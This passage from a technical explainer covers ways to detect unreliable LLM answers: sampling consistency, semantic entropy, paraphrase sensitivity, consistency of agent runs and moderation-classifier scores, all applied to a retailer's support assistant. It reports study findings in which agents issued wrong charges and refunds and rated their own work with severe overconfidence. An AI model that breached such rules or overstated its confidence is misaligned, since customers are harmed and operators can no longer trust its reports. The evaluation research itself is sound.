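Suppose the retailer's operator asks the assistant ten times how long a customer has to return headphones. Seven replies give 30 days, two give 14 and one gives 60, so agreement is 0.7. The operator can also score the reply the customer received by the share of the ten replies that match it. A reply of 60 days would score 0.1.

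Measuring volatility across repeated answers works best when software can easily compare them, as in the tests by Müller and colleagues. Free text takes more work. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) splits each reply into separate claims, then divides the number of claims two replies share by the number of distinct claims across both. If one reply makes four claims, another makes five and they share three, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. The drawback is that an extra true claim lowers the score as much as a contradiction does.

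### SelfCheckGPT

In a long reply, a single agreement score doesn't show which sentence to check. SelfCheckGPT therefore scores each sentence separately. It samples $N$ more replies to the same prompt and compares the sentence with each of them. One version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score for sentence $r_i$ is the average probability that a sample $S^n$ contradicts it:

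$$\text{score}(r_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

Suppose the assistant writes that customers have 60 days, and the probabilities that four sampled answers contradict this are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.05. The sentence scores 0.70, the average of the four, where 1 is the most suspicious.

Another version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. A sample that never mentions the return window doesn't support the sentence, so it should count against it. This helps catch invented details, but it also penalises true details that the other samples leave out.

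Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 wrote about people, with 20 samples per passage. Annotators found some false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are false with the share of false sentences that get flagged. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83.2 out of 100, and they report considerably higher scores for SelfCheckGPT. But random guessing scored 73.0, because so many sentences were false. At the retailer, where one reply in ten is wrong, a detector of the same quality would raise far more false alarms for each error it found.

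Some later detectors use comparisons that take less compute. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* counts how often each word in a reply, or a close synonym, appears across the samples. A count like this could easily miss a misplaced "not", since the word is common in any set of replies.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy because ordinary entropy treats "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as different answers. Their method has three steps:

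1. Sample $M$ answers to the prompt.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. An NLI model makes this judgement with the question attached to each answer, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, $c$, and compute the entropy over the groups:

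$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Grouping the two Paris answers gives them a combined probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

Farquhar and colleagues added a version for models that don't reveal their probabilities, which uses each group's share of the samples instead. The return-window replies form groups of seven, two and one, so

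$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

The entropy of ten replies reaches its maximum of 2.30 when each reply has a different meaning. It is 0 when the replies are identical, whether they are all right or all wrong.

Semantic entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If seven replies say 30 days and three say 14, the entropy is 0.61. If the three minority replies all differ from one another, it is 0.94, although agreement is 0.7 in both cases. Entropy describes the whole set of samples, not any one reply, so in the earlier example it is 0.80 whether the customer was told 30 days or 60. Farquhar and colleagues largely avoided this problem by judging accuracy on a separate answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which is usually the model's most likely answer. An operator whose assistant runs at a higher temperature should also check whether the reply it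 sent belongs to the largest group.

Scores from different implementations may not be comparable. The estimate printed in the 2023 paper averages $-\ln P(c \mid x)$ over the groups, giving small groups as much weight as large ones. The 2024 paper's estimate weights each group by its probability. For the shares above, the first gives 1.42 and the second gives 0.80, so a threshold chosen for one would be wrong for the other.

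### Results on older and newer models

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school maths. They took ten samples per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for separating right answers from wrong ones. P(True) scored 0.698, ordinary entropy 0.691 and a probe trained on the models' activations 0.687. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

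The researchers withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. An assistant that can look up the retailer's policies is closer to a model that has been given those passages.

For longer text, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that it would answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and averaged the entropy of the answers over the questions. This detected errors better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But once they discarded the most suspicious 20% of claims, P(True) was slightly better at detecting errors among the rest.

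More recent results are mixed. Cherif compared six detectors on 600 responses from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, taking five samples for the methods that needed them. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.638, below the 0.688 of a self-evaluation method. Semantic entropy gave higher scores to correct responses than to false ones, the reverse of what it should do. The rate of false answers varied 37-fold between the three subject areas, so these pooled figures may partly reflect which subjects produce varied answers rather than which answers are wrong. Results from models this small are also weak evidence about the ones a retailer would deploy. An operator can't assume an AUROC of 0.79 for a current model, and needs to check against labelled replies whether higher scores even indicate wrong answers.

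### Errors that repeat

Volatility can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. To see why, suppose a customer asks whether the shop accepts opened headphones, the right answer is yes, and the assistant says so with probability $p$. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, the average error is $1-p$, which splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

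Bias is the distance between the assistant's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Repeated sampling measures only variance.

| Chance of a right answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Agreement over many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
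| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

An assistant that is right 90% of the time has the same variance and agreement as one that is wrong 90% of the time. An assistant that is always wrong, such as one that keeps giving an outdated return window, gets the safest possible score on both measures.

Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't cover consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data or systematic failures of reasoning. How much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors are consistent. Yax and colleagues suggest that probes may miss some of these errors too.

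### How much of the error varies

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of several models' error comes from variance. They wanted to know whether highly capable models would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their measure, which they call error-incoherence, adds up the variance over a set of questions $q_i$ and divides it by the total error:

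$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

A value of 0 means all the error is consistent, and a value of 1 means all of it varies from sample to sample. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge and coding, usually with at least 30 samples per question.

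The varying share was higher on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers also compared samples for the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer samples had a clearly higher varying share, although their accuracy was about the same. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing the varying share for every model except Sonnet 4.

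On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, the share of their error that came from variation across repeated answers fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

These results suggest that repeated sampling could expose a larger share of the errors on long, difficult tasks than on short, easy ones. Many customer-service questions are short and easy. If the pattern holds for them, a larger model would make fewer mistakes but consistently repeat a larger share of the remaining ones, and comparing its answers would not reveal those.

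But a higher varying share doesn't mean a worse model. In the yes-or-no example, the varying share is $p(1-p)/(1-p)$, which equals $p$, so an assistant that improves from 10% right to 60% right also raises its varying share from 10% to 60%. The multiple-choice figures also include some variation that an operator wouldn't see when repeating one prompt, because the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples.

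Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues took 320 samples from o4-mini for each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. An operator who sends customers the majority answer will therefore remove some erratic mistakes but none that the assistant makes every time.

### False claims that follow from other false claims

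A model can also produce a consistent error partway through a reply. Suppose the retailer's assistant invents a "Gold Care" protection plan. The plan is now part of the text the model is continuing, so the next sentence may describe its price without any sign of doubt. Researchers call this snowballing. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured it by having a Claude model with web search check the claims in long factual replies. In Qwen3-8B replies that mixed true and false claims, a claim was false 50% of the time after a false one and 29% of the time after a true one.

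Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy flags these later claims, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each false claim, an NLI model sorted 25 other replies to the same prompt by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score was the entropy over these three groups. The average score was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The later claims also outnumbered the first ones, 10,900 to 2,858.

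Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model's own uncertainty rises at the first false claim and then halves within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model lasts several tokens longer. Chakrabarti concludes that a detector based only on the model's own probabilities is "blind" to what follows.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The test compares two sets of false claims, but a detector has to separate false claims from true ones. If entropy also falls for true claims later in a reply, it might still separate the two as well as it does earlier in the reply.

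The scoring method could also explain part of the drop. The 25 comparison replies started from the original prompt, so most would probably never mention a Gold Care plan. If none of the 25 supports or contradicts its price, they form one group, the entropy is 0 and the invention looks safe. The yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT would give the same sentence the most suspicious score, because none of the replies supports it. Chakrabarti leaves a direct comparison of detectors on these later claims to future work.

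An operator could instead ask a new question about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the biographies. The wording would matter, because asking "What does the Gold Care plan cost?" might lead the assistant to invent the plan again. Asking "Which protection plans do you sell?" avoids presupposing that the plan exists.

### False alarms and grouping mistakes

High volatility doesn't always mean that a model is guessing. If a customer asks for a gift idea for a ten-year-old, the assistant could make ten different suggestions in ten samples, all of them good. Semantic entropy would be 2.30, the same as for ten different guesses.

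Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variety in the possible answers, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, while Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two. The retailer's operator could account for this distinction by setting different volatility thresholds for policy questions, which should have one answer, and product recommendations, which should have several.

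Questions with a single right answer can also cause false alarms if the grouping is too strict. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. LLaMA 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Similarly, if five replies are "30 days" and five are "30 days with a receipt", the entropy is 0.69. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether the shop requires a receipt.

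The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it can hide disagreement. If the grouping model puts "30 days" and "14 days" together, the entropy could be 0.

Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping model by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Small error rates add up over a set of answers. The method compares each new answer with one member of an existing group, so ten answers with the same meaning need nine comparisons. If each comparison is right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, there is a 37% chance that the method will wrongly split the group at least once. Farquhar and colleagues later used GPT-3.5 for the grouping because its judgements agreed well with people's. An operator can also check the grouping by hand by reading a few dozen pairs of replies, particularly pairs that differ only in a number, a date or a condition.

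### The cost of sampling

Generating ten extra samples for each of the retailer's 10,000 daily replies would add 100,000 samples a day. Grouping them takes relatively little compute, because the NLI model that Kuhn and colleagues used has only 1.5 billion parameters. Checking sentences with a language model takes more. The yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT requires 100 separate judgements to check a five-sentence reply against 20 samples.

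Taking fewer samples saves money but makes rare answers easier to miss. If the assistant gives a different answer 10% of the time, the chance that ten samples all miss it is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. With 20 samples it is 12%. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough for good results, but they measured how well entropy predicted accuracy over many questions, not how reliably it caught a rare answer to one of them.

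Operators can use different detectors for different replies. Cherif's routing method chooses a cheaper or more expensive detector according to the input, and reportedly cuts costs by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality. The retailer's operator could also limit repeated sampling to topics where mistakes are expensive, such as refunds.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely token, so repeated answers should be identical. In practice they often differ, for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to changes in server load.

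Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may split up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the scores the model gives to candidate next tokens. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token.

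The lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other 8. Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

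When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change also slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after the lab improved part of the new code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models, that builds on this work.

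Repeating a prompt at temperature zero is a poor way to measure volatility. On an ordinary server, the result depends partly on other people's requests. If the server is deterministic, ten replies to the same prompt will always match, so semantic entropy will be 0 even if the model is guessing.

Volatility tests need a higher temperature, but researchers disagree about how much the exact setting matters. Kuhn and colleagues found that it could significantly affect how well semantic entropy worked, while Farquhar and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 1, did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details. An operator can avoid the question by applying a threshold at the same temperature used to choose it. Lowering the temperature makes replies agree more often without making them more accurate, so a threshold chosen at 1 would let through more errors at 0.5.

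## Volatility under rewording and across agent runs

Repeated sampling keeps the prompt the same, so it measures only how much the answer varies by chance. Customers word the same question differently, and the wording can change the answer. Suppose the retailer's assistant says yes on every run to "Do you take back opened headphones?" and no on every run to "Can I return headphones if I've opened the box?" Ten samples of either prompt all agree, so semantic entropy is 0 for each, and the operator finds the contradiction only by asking in both wordings.

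If $p_w$ is the chance of a right answer with wording $w$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $W$ wordings, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\sum_w p_w(1-p_w)}_{\text{between samples}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\sum_w (p_w-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

In the headphones example, $p_w$ is 1 for one wording and 0 for the other, so the total variance is 0.25, all of it between wordings. If the assistant instead had a 50% chance of being right with either wording, the same variance would all be between samples, and resampling one prompt would be enough to detect it.

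### How often rewording changes the result

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and maths questions. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased each question, and automatic checks removed paraphrases that were near copies or changed the meaning. Human reviewers read about 1,250 of the pairs and confirmed that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing, depending on the dataset. The models answered with sampling turned off. The researchers compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across all the wordings.

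| Model and questions | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result | Questions where the two results differ | Questions with more than one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, obscure facts | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, school maths | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, common misconceptions | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, competition maths | 58.9% | 54.3% | 23.3% | 27.1% |

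Overall accuracy barely changes in most rows because gains on some questions offset losses on others. An operator who compared only the accuracy scores before and after rewording a test set would wrongly conclude that wording hardly matters.

On factual questions, a model could answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline to answer, so a changed result wasn't always the switch between correct and incorrect answers that Faghih and colleagues describe. Qwen3 0.6B got none of the obscure facts right, yet its result changed on 9.1% of them, so it must have been switching between wrong answers and declining. Maths answers could only be right or wrong, so every change there was between the two. Some of the GPT models' changes may have nothing to do with wording, since hosted models can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero.

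Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and reasoning before answering helped, though neither removed the problem. When models wrote their own paraphrases before answering, six of the seven tested got more of the obscure facts right, but mostly because they declined less often. Qwen3 8B's share of right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%.

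Two other studies found smaller effects, but neither looked at whether individual answers went from right to wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared replies from 42 models to open-ended prompts. Average similarity was 0.821 between replies to the same prompt and 0.781 between replies to a prompt and its paraphrases. Text similarity is a crude measure because "you can return them" and "you can't return them" are nearly the same text. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models dilemmas such as whether to get a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It detected no reliable shift across 262 checked paraphrases in how often the models put the living subject first. But GPT-4.1's results on obscure facts show that an overall rate can stay the same while many individual answers change.

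Rewording also affects the models that operators use to label replies. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low agreement between a judge model's verdicts when researchers reworded its instructions. Some of the disagreement may come from changes in meaning, since people rated the instructions' equivalence at only 76 out of 100 on average.

### Errors that survive every phrasing

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use rewording to sort errors into types. They take a question that a model gets wrong and try up to 30 paraphrases, along with different instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt gives the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does but the model expresses doubt in at least one reply, they label it expressed uncertainty. If every reply is a confident error, they call it a "confabulation".

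That last term is confusing, because Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that are arbitrary and change from one random draw to the next. The two definitions overlap only in part:

| The model's confident answers to one question | Term in Farquhar and colleagues | Term in Kim and colleagues | Does volatility reveal a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong, by chance | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Usually |
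| Always wrong, with a different answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation | Yes |
| Always wrong, with the same answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | No |

Kim and colleagues distinguish two types of error, which are called "phrasing-dependent" and "persistent" here for clarity. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, without giving the models any documents to consult. Of the questions the models got wrong, 62% were phrasing-dependent, 36% were persistent and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction that let the models say "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Operators can easily add such an instruction, but these figures overstate its benefit. A question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt even once during the test, so a customer who asks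 it might still get a confident error most of the time.

A right answer under at least one phrasing may be a lucky guess, though the researchers take it as evidence that the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. A model with a 2% chance of guessing correctly has a 45% chance of at least one right answer in 30 independent attempts. On a yes-or-no question, it would almost certainly get one. The researchers checked that their paraphrases gave away no hints, but that doesn't rule out luck. Even on the phrasing-dependent questions, the median share of paraphrases that produced a right answer was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. The test also counts right answers that appear after a change in sampling settings, so "phrasing-dependent" includes some errors that resampling alone would fix.

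Persistent errors were much harder to correct than phrasing-dependent ones. Methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the phrasing-dependent errors they detected, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. At first, the uncertainty-based methods missed about a third of each type. Once the models could say "I don't know", those methods missed half of the few persistent errors that remained and 36% of the phrasing-dependent ones. These averages cover seven methods that differed widely. All seven used only the original question, so the definition of a persistent error doesn't by itself explain the gap.

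An operator can't sort errors this way without knowing the right answers, so the test is more useful for diagnosis than for choosing which live replies to review. The retailer's team could take the wrong replies its reviewers have already found and reword each question about ten times, since the labels mostly settled by then. If the assistant never gets a question about warranties right, it probably needs to be given the warranty policy. If it gets the question right in some wordings, changing its instructions may be enough.

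### Measuring consistency across agent runs

Volatility takes more forms in an agent, a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund. Two runs of the same task can differ in their result, steps and cost. The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures each of these separately.

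Outcome consistency depends on $\hat p_t$, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task $t$. The researchers divide the variance of the results, $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, by its maximum of 0.25, subtract the quotient from 1 and average over all tasks. For a single task, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{0.25} = (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores $(1.6-1)^2 = 0.36$, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The score is low because even a fairly good agent is hard to rely on. If five customers make the same refund request and the agent has an 80% chance of handling each one correctly, it will get at least one right 99.97% of the time, but all five only 33% of the time.

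An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1, so high consistency doesn't make an agent safe. The score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent with an overall accuracy of $A$ can't score below $(2A-1)^2$. At 60% accuracy, the score can be anywhere from 0.04, if the agent succeeds 60% of the time on every task, to 1, if it always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks. At 95% accuracy, the score is at least 0.81. Using only five runs also inflates the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average.

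Two more measures compare the agent's steps in each pair of runs. The first compares how often each type of action appears, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of proportions. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. Each result is subtracted from 1, so a score of 1 means the two runs are identical on that measure.

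Suppose the retailer's agent usually looks up the order, checks the returns policy and then issues a refund. Two other runs compare with that one as follows, using logarithms to base 2 for the divergence:

| Other run | Similarity of action frequencies | Similarity of action order |
|---|---|---|
| Check policy, look up order, refund | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Look up order, refund | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The first run only swaps two harmless lookups, while the second issues a refund without checking the policy. Yet when Rabanser and colleagues average the two measures into one score, the second run is rated more similar to the usual run (0.74) than the first is (0.67).

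The last measure covers variation in resource use. For each resource, such as money, time or tool calls, it divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. It then averages these ratios and applies $e^{-x}$, so 1 means no variation. If successful runs cost 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the score for money is $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$. A low score means budgeting is harder, but it doesn't mean the results are wrong.

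### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26. Each model attempted each task five times.

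Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents chose similar types of actions from run to run, but the order of those actions varied much more. Their costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Over about two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Another likely reason is that an agent that fails repeatedly gets a high consistency score under the formula. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to 0. The researchers give this reason for some models' higher consistency on the hardest GAIA tasks.

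They also measured robustness as an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most models coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. Models varied much more in their sensitivity to paraphrased instructions. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the task can send an agent to the wrong websites.

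This ratio misses changes that cancel out. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B's most common result differed from the original on 23% of the misconception questions. It would still score a perfect 1 on them, because its average accuracy across wordings was slightly higher than on the original. Some paraphrases also changed the task's difficulty. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while a paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which removes most of the reasoning.

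The study keeps safety out of its overall reliability score so that a good average can't offset a rare disaster. For safety, it multiplies the share of tasks in which an agent broke a rule by the average severity of those breaches, which has the same form as output risk. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach, and the newest models had the fewest breaches overall. GPT-4o judged the breaches, and most were rated low or moderate in severity. Those ratings may be too mild, because its instructions describe a score of 6 to 8 as "high", with exposing personal data as an example, but the formula counts that score as medium and gives it half weight.

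The results may not carry over to a retailer's own agent. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and returns their output, for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that another scaffold could give different results. They also set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so an agent that runs at a higher temperature may be less consistent. They ran reasoning models at the providers' default settings, which makes those models harder to compare with the others.

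### Agents' confidence in finished tasks

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Calibration was clearly better in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stalled on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A model can be well calibrated without discriminating well, as Model A was.

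Every agent tested on τ-bench was severely overconfident, and newer Claude models were only modestly better. Accepting only the most confident results worked no better than accepting results at random, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it helped modestly. With only 26 tasks, small differences between models mean little, but τ-bench is the benchmark closest to the retailer's work, and its results give little reason to rely on an agent's own confidence rating. Calibration was worse on the full set of 50 tasks, partly because a faulty answer key can mark correct work as wrong, which makes a confident agent look overconfident.

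Comparing several runs may work better than relying on an agent's stated confidence. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required looking up several documents. On a subset of 100 questions with five runs each, variation between runs had an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B. The agents' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55, where guessing would give 0.5.

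Mehta also tested a rule that accepted an answer only when three runs agreed. For those three models, accuracy rose from 74–82% to 87–88%, but the rule accepted answers in only 54–62% of cases. The retailer's team can review only 2% of replies, so it couldn't review everything the rule rejected. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rule barely helped, raising accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. Sending the majority answer raised accuracy by at most two points for any model, because agents often repeated the same mistake.

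Repeating an agent's task is also harder than repeating a question. The operator can't refund a customer five times to see whether the runs agree, so the extra runs must use a copy of the order system, where their actions have no real effect.

### When a different route matters

If an agent looks up the order before the policy in one run and after it in another, the difference is not an error as long as the refund is correct both times. Varying the steps can even help, because an agent that can do a task in several ways may cope better when one of them fails. But it also makes the agent's work harder to audit, since a reviewer can't compare each run with one standard sequence. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the similarity of steps out of the score where flexibility is useful.

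Varied routes can still be a warning sign. In Mehta's tests, when an agent used at most two different action sequences in ten runs of a question, its accuracy was 82–87%, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, accuracy was 41–65%. Much of this gap comes from difficulty, because hard questions lead to both more varied routes and more errors. After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between varied routes and errors was still substantial for Gemini 3 Pro, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude. Variation may still be a useful signal for an operator who doesn't know in advance which tasks are hard, but it doesn't show that the variation caused the errors.

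*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. Agents that varied in which tools they used, or in what order, were more likely to fail. Variation in the details they passed to a tool, such as the wording of a search, had no significant relation to success. This result should be applied carefully to customer service, where one of those details may be the amount of a refund. An agent that refunds $40 in one run and $400 in the next uses the same tool at the same point, so measures based only on types of action would score the two runs as identical.

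For a refund agent, checking the steps that matter is more direct than measuring how similar the runs are. The operator can set rules that the agent must verify the customer's identity before it opens an account, check the policy before it issues a refund, and never refund more than the customer paid. Software can test each run against these rules, and a run that breaks one needs review even if every other run broke it too.

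## Distance to a policy boundary as scored by a moderation classifier

Software can easily check that a refund doesn't exceed what the customer paid. Rules against insulting customers or promising unauthorised discounts are harder to check, because a breach could take almost any wording. For these rules, an operator can use a moderation classifier, which gives each text a score. The gap between that score and a threshold is one measure of policy proximity.

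### From a written policy to a score

A developer usually first divides the policy into categories, such as threats or hate speech. People or models then label example texts as safe or unsafe, and the developer trains a guard model on those labels. Most of the guard models discussed here are language models that output their classification as a token, such as "safe" or "unsafe".

A moderation classifier learns where the policy boundary is from its training examples. OpenAI filled sentence templates with either a demographic group or an object such as "black blanket", which produced hateful and harmless sentences in almost the same words. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier classifier's area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, according to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*.

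The guard's score is the probability of the "unsafe" token, rescaled so that it and the "safe" token add up to 1. If their raw scores are $z_u$ and $z_s$, then

$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}, \qquad \text{distance} = |p - \tau|$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Raw scores of 3.1 for "unsafe" and 2.0 for "safe" give 0.75, which is 0.25 from a threshold of 0.5. Dividing both raw scores by a temperature of 2 gives 0.63, and the distance falls to 0.13. The text is the same in both cases, so distances are comparable only at the same temperature.

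The choice of scale can change which of two texts is nearer the boundary. With a threshold of 0.9, a score of 0.80 is 0.10 away and a score of 0.99 is 0.09 away, so the second is slightly closer. In log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the distances are 0.8 and 2.4, so the first is much closer. An operator who reviews the texts nearest the boundary should pick one scale and test it on labelled replies.

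### Probability, severity and similarity

An operator might confuse the probability of a violation with its severity or with the text's similarity to the policy. Suppose the retailer's policy says that the assistant must not offer discounts:

| Reply | Probability of a breach | Cost of the breach | Similarity to the policy's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our policy says I must not offer discounts." | Very low | None | Very high |
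| "I'll take 5% off your $20 order." | High | $1 | Moderate |
| "You can have the $2,000 laptop for half price." | High | $1,000 | Low |

Only the first column of numbers measures which side of the policy boundary a reply is on. Severity also matters for output risk, but a moderation classifier can assign the same confidence to a $1 breach and a $1,000 one.

Similarity is the easiest measure to misuse. Software can convert the reply and the policy into numerical vectors that represent their meaning and compute the cosine of the angle between them. The result shows whether they concern the same subject, which helps to find the relevant rule, but not whether the reply follows it. A reply that correctly refuses a discount may be closer to the rule on discounts than a reply that breaks it.

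Similarity becomes more useful when a developer trains the points of comparison on labelled examples. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, did this with ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images. It compares each input with learned reference points for safe and harmful content. With one point of each kind, the score would be

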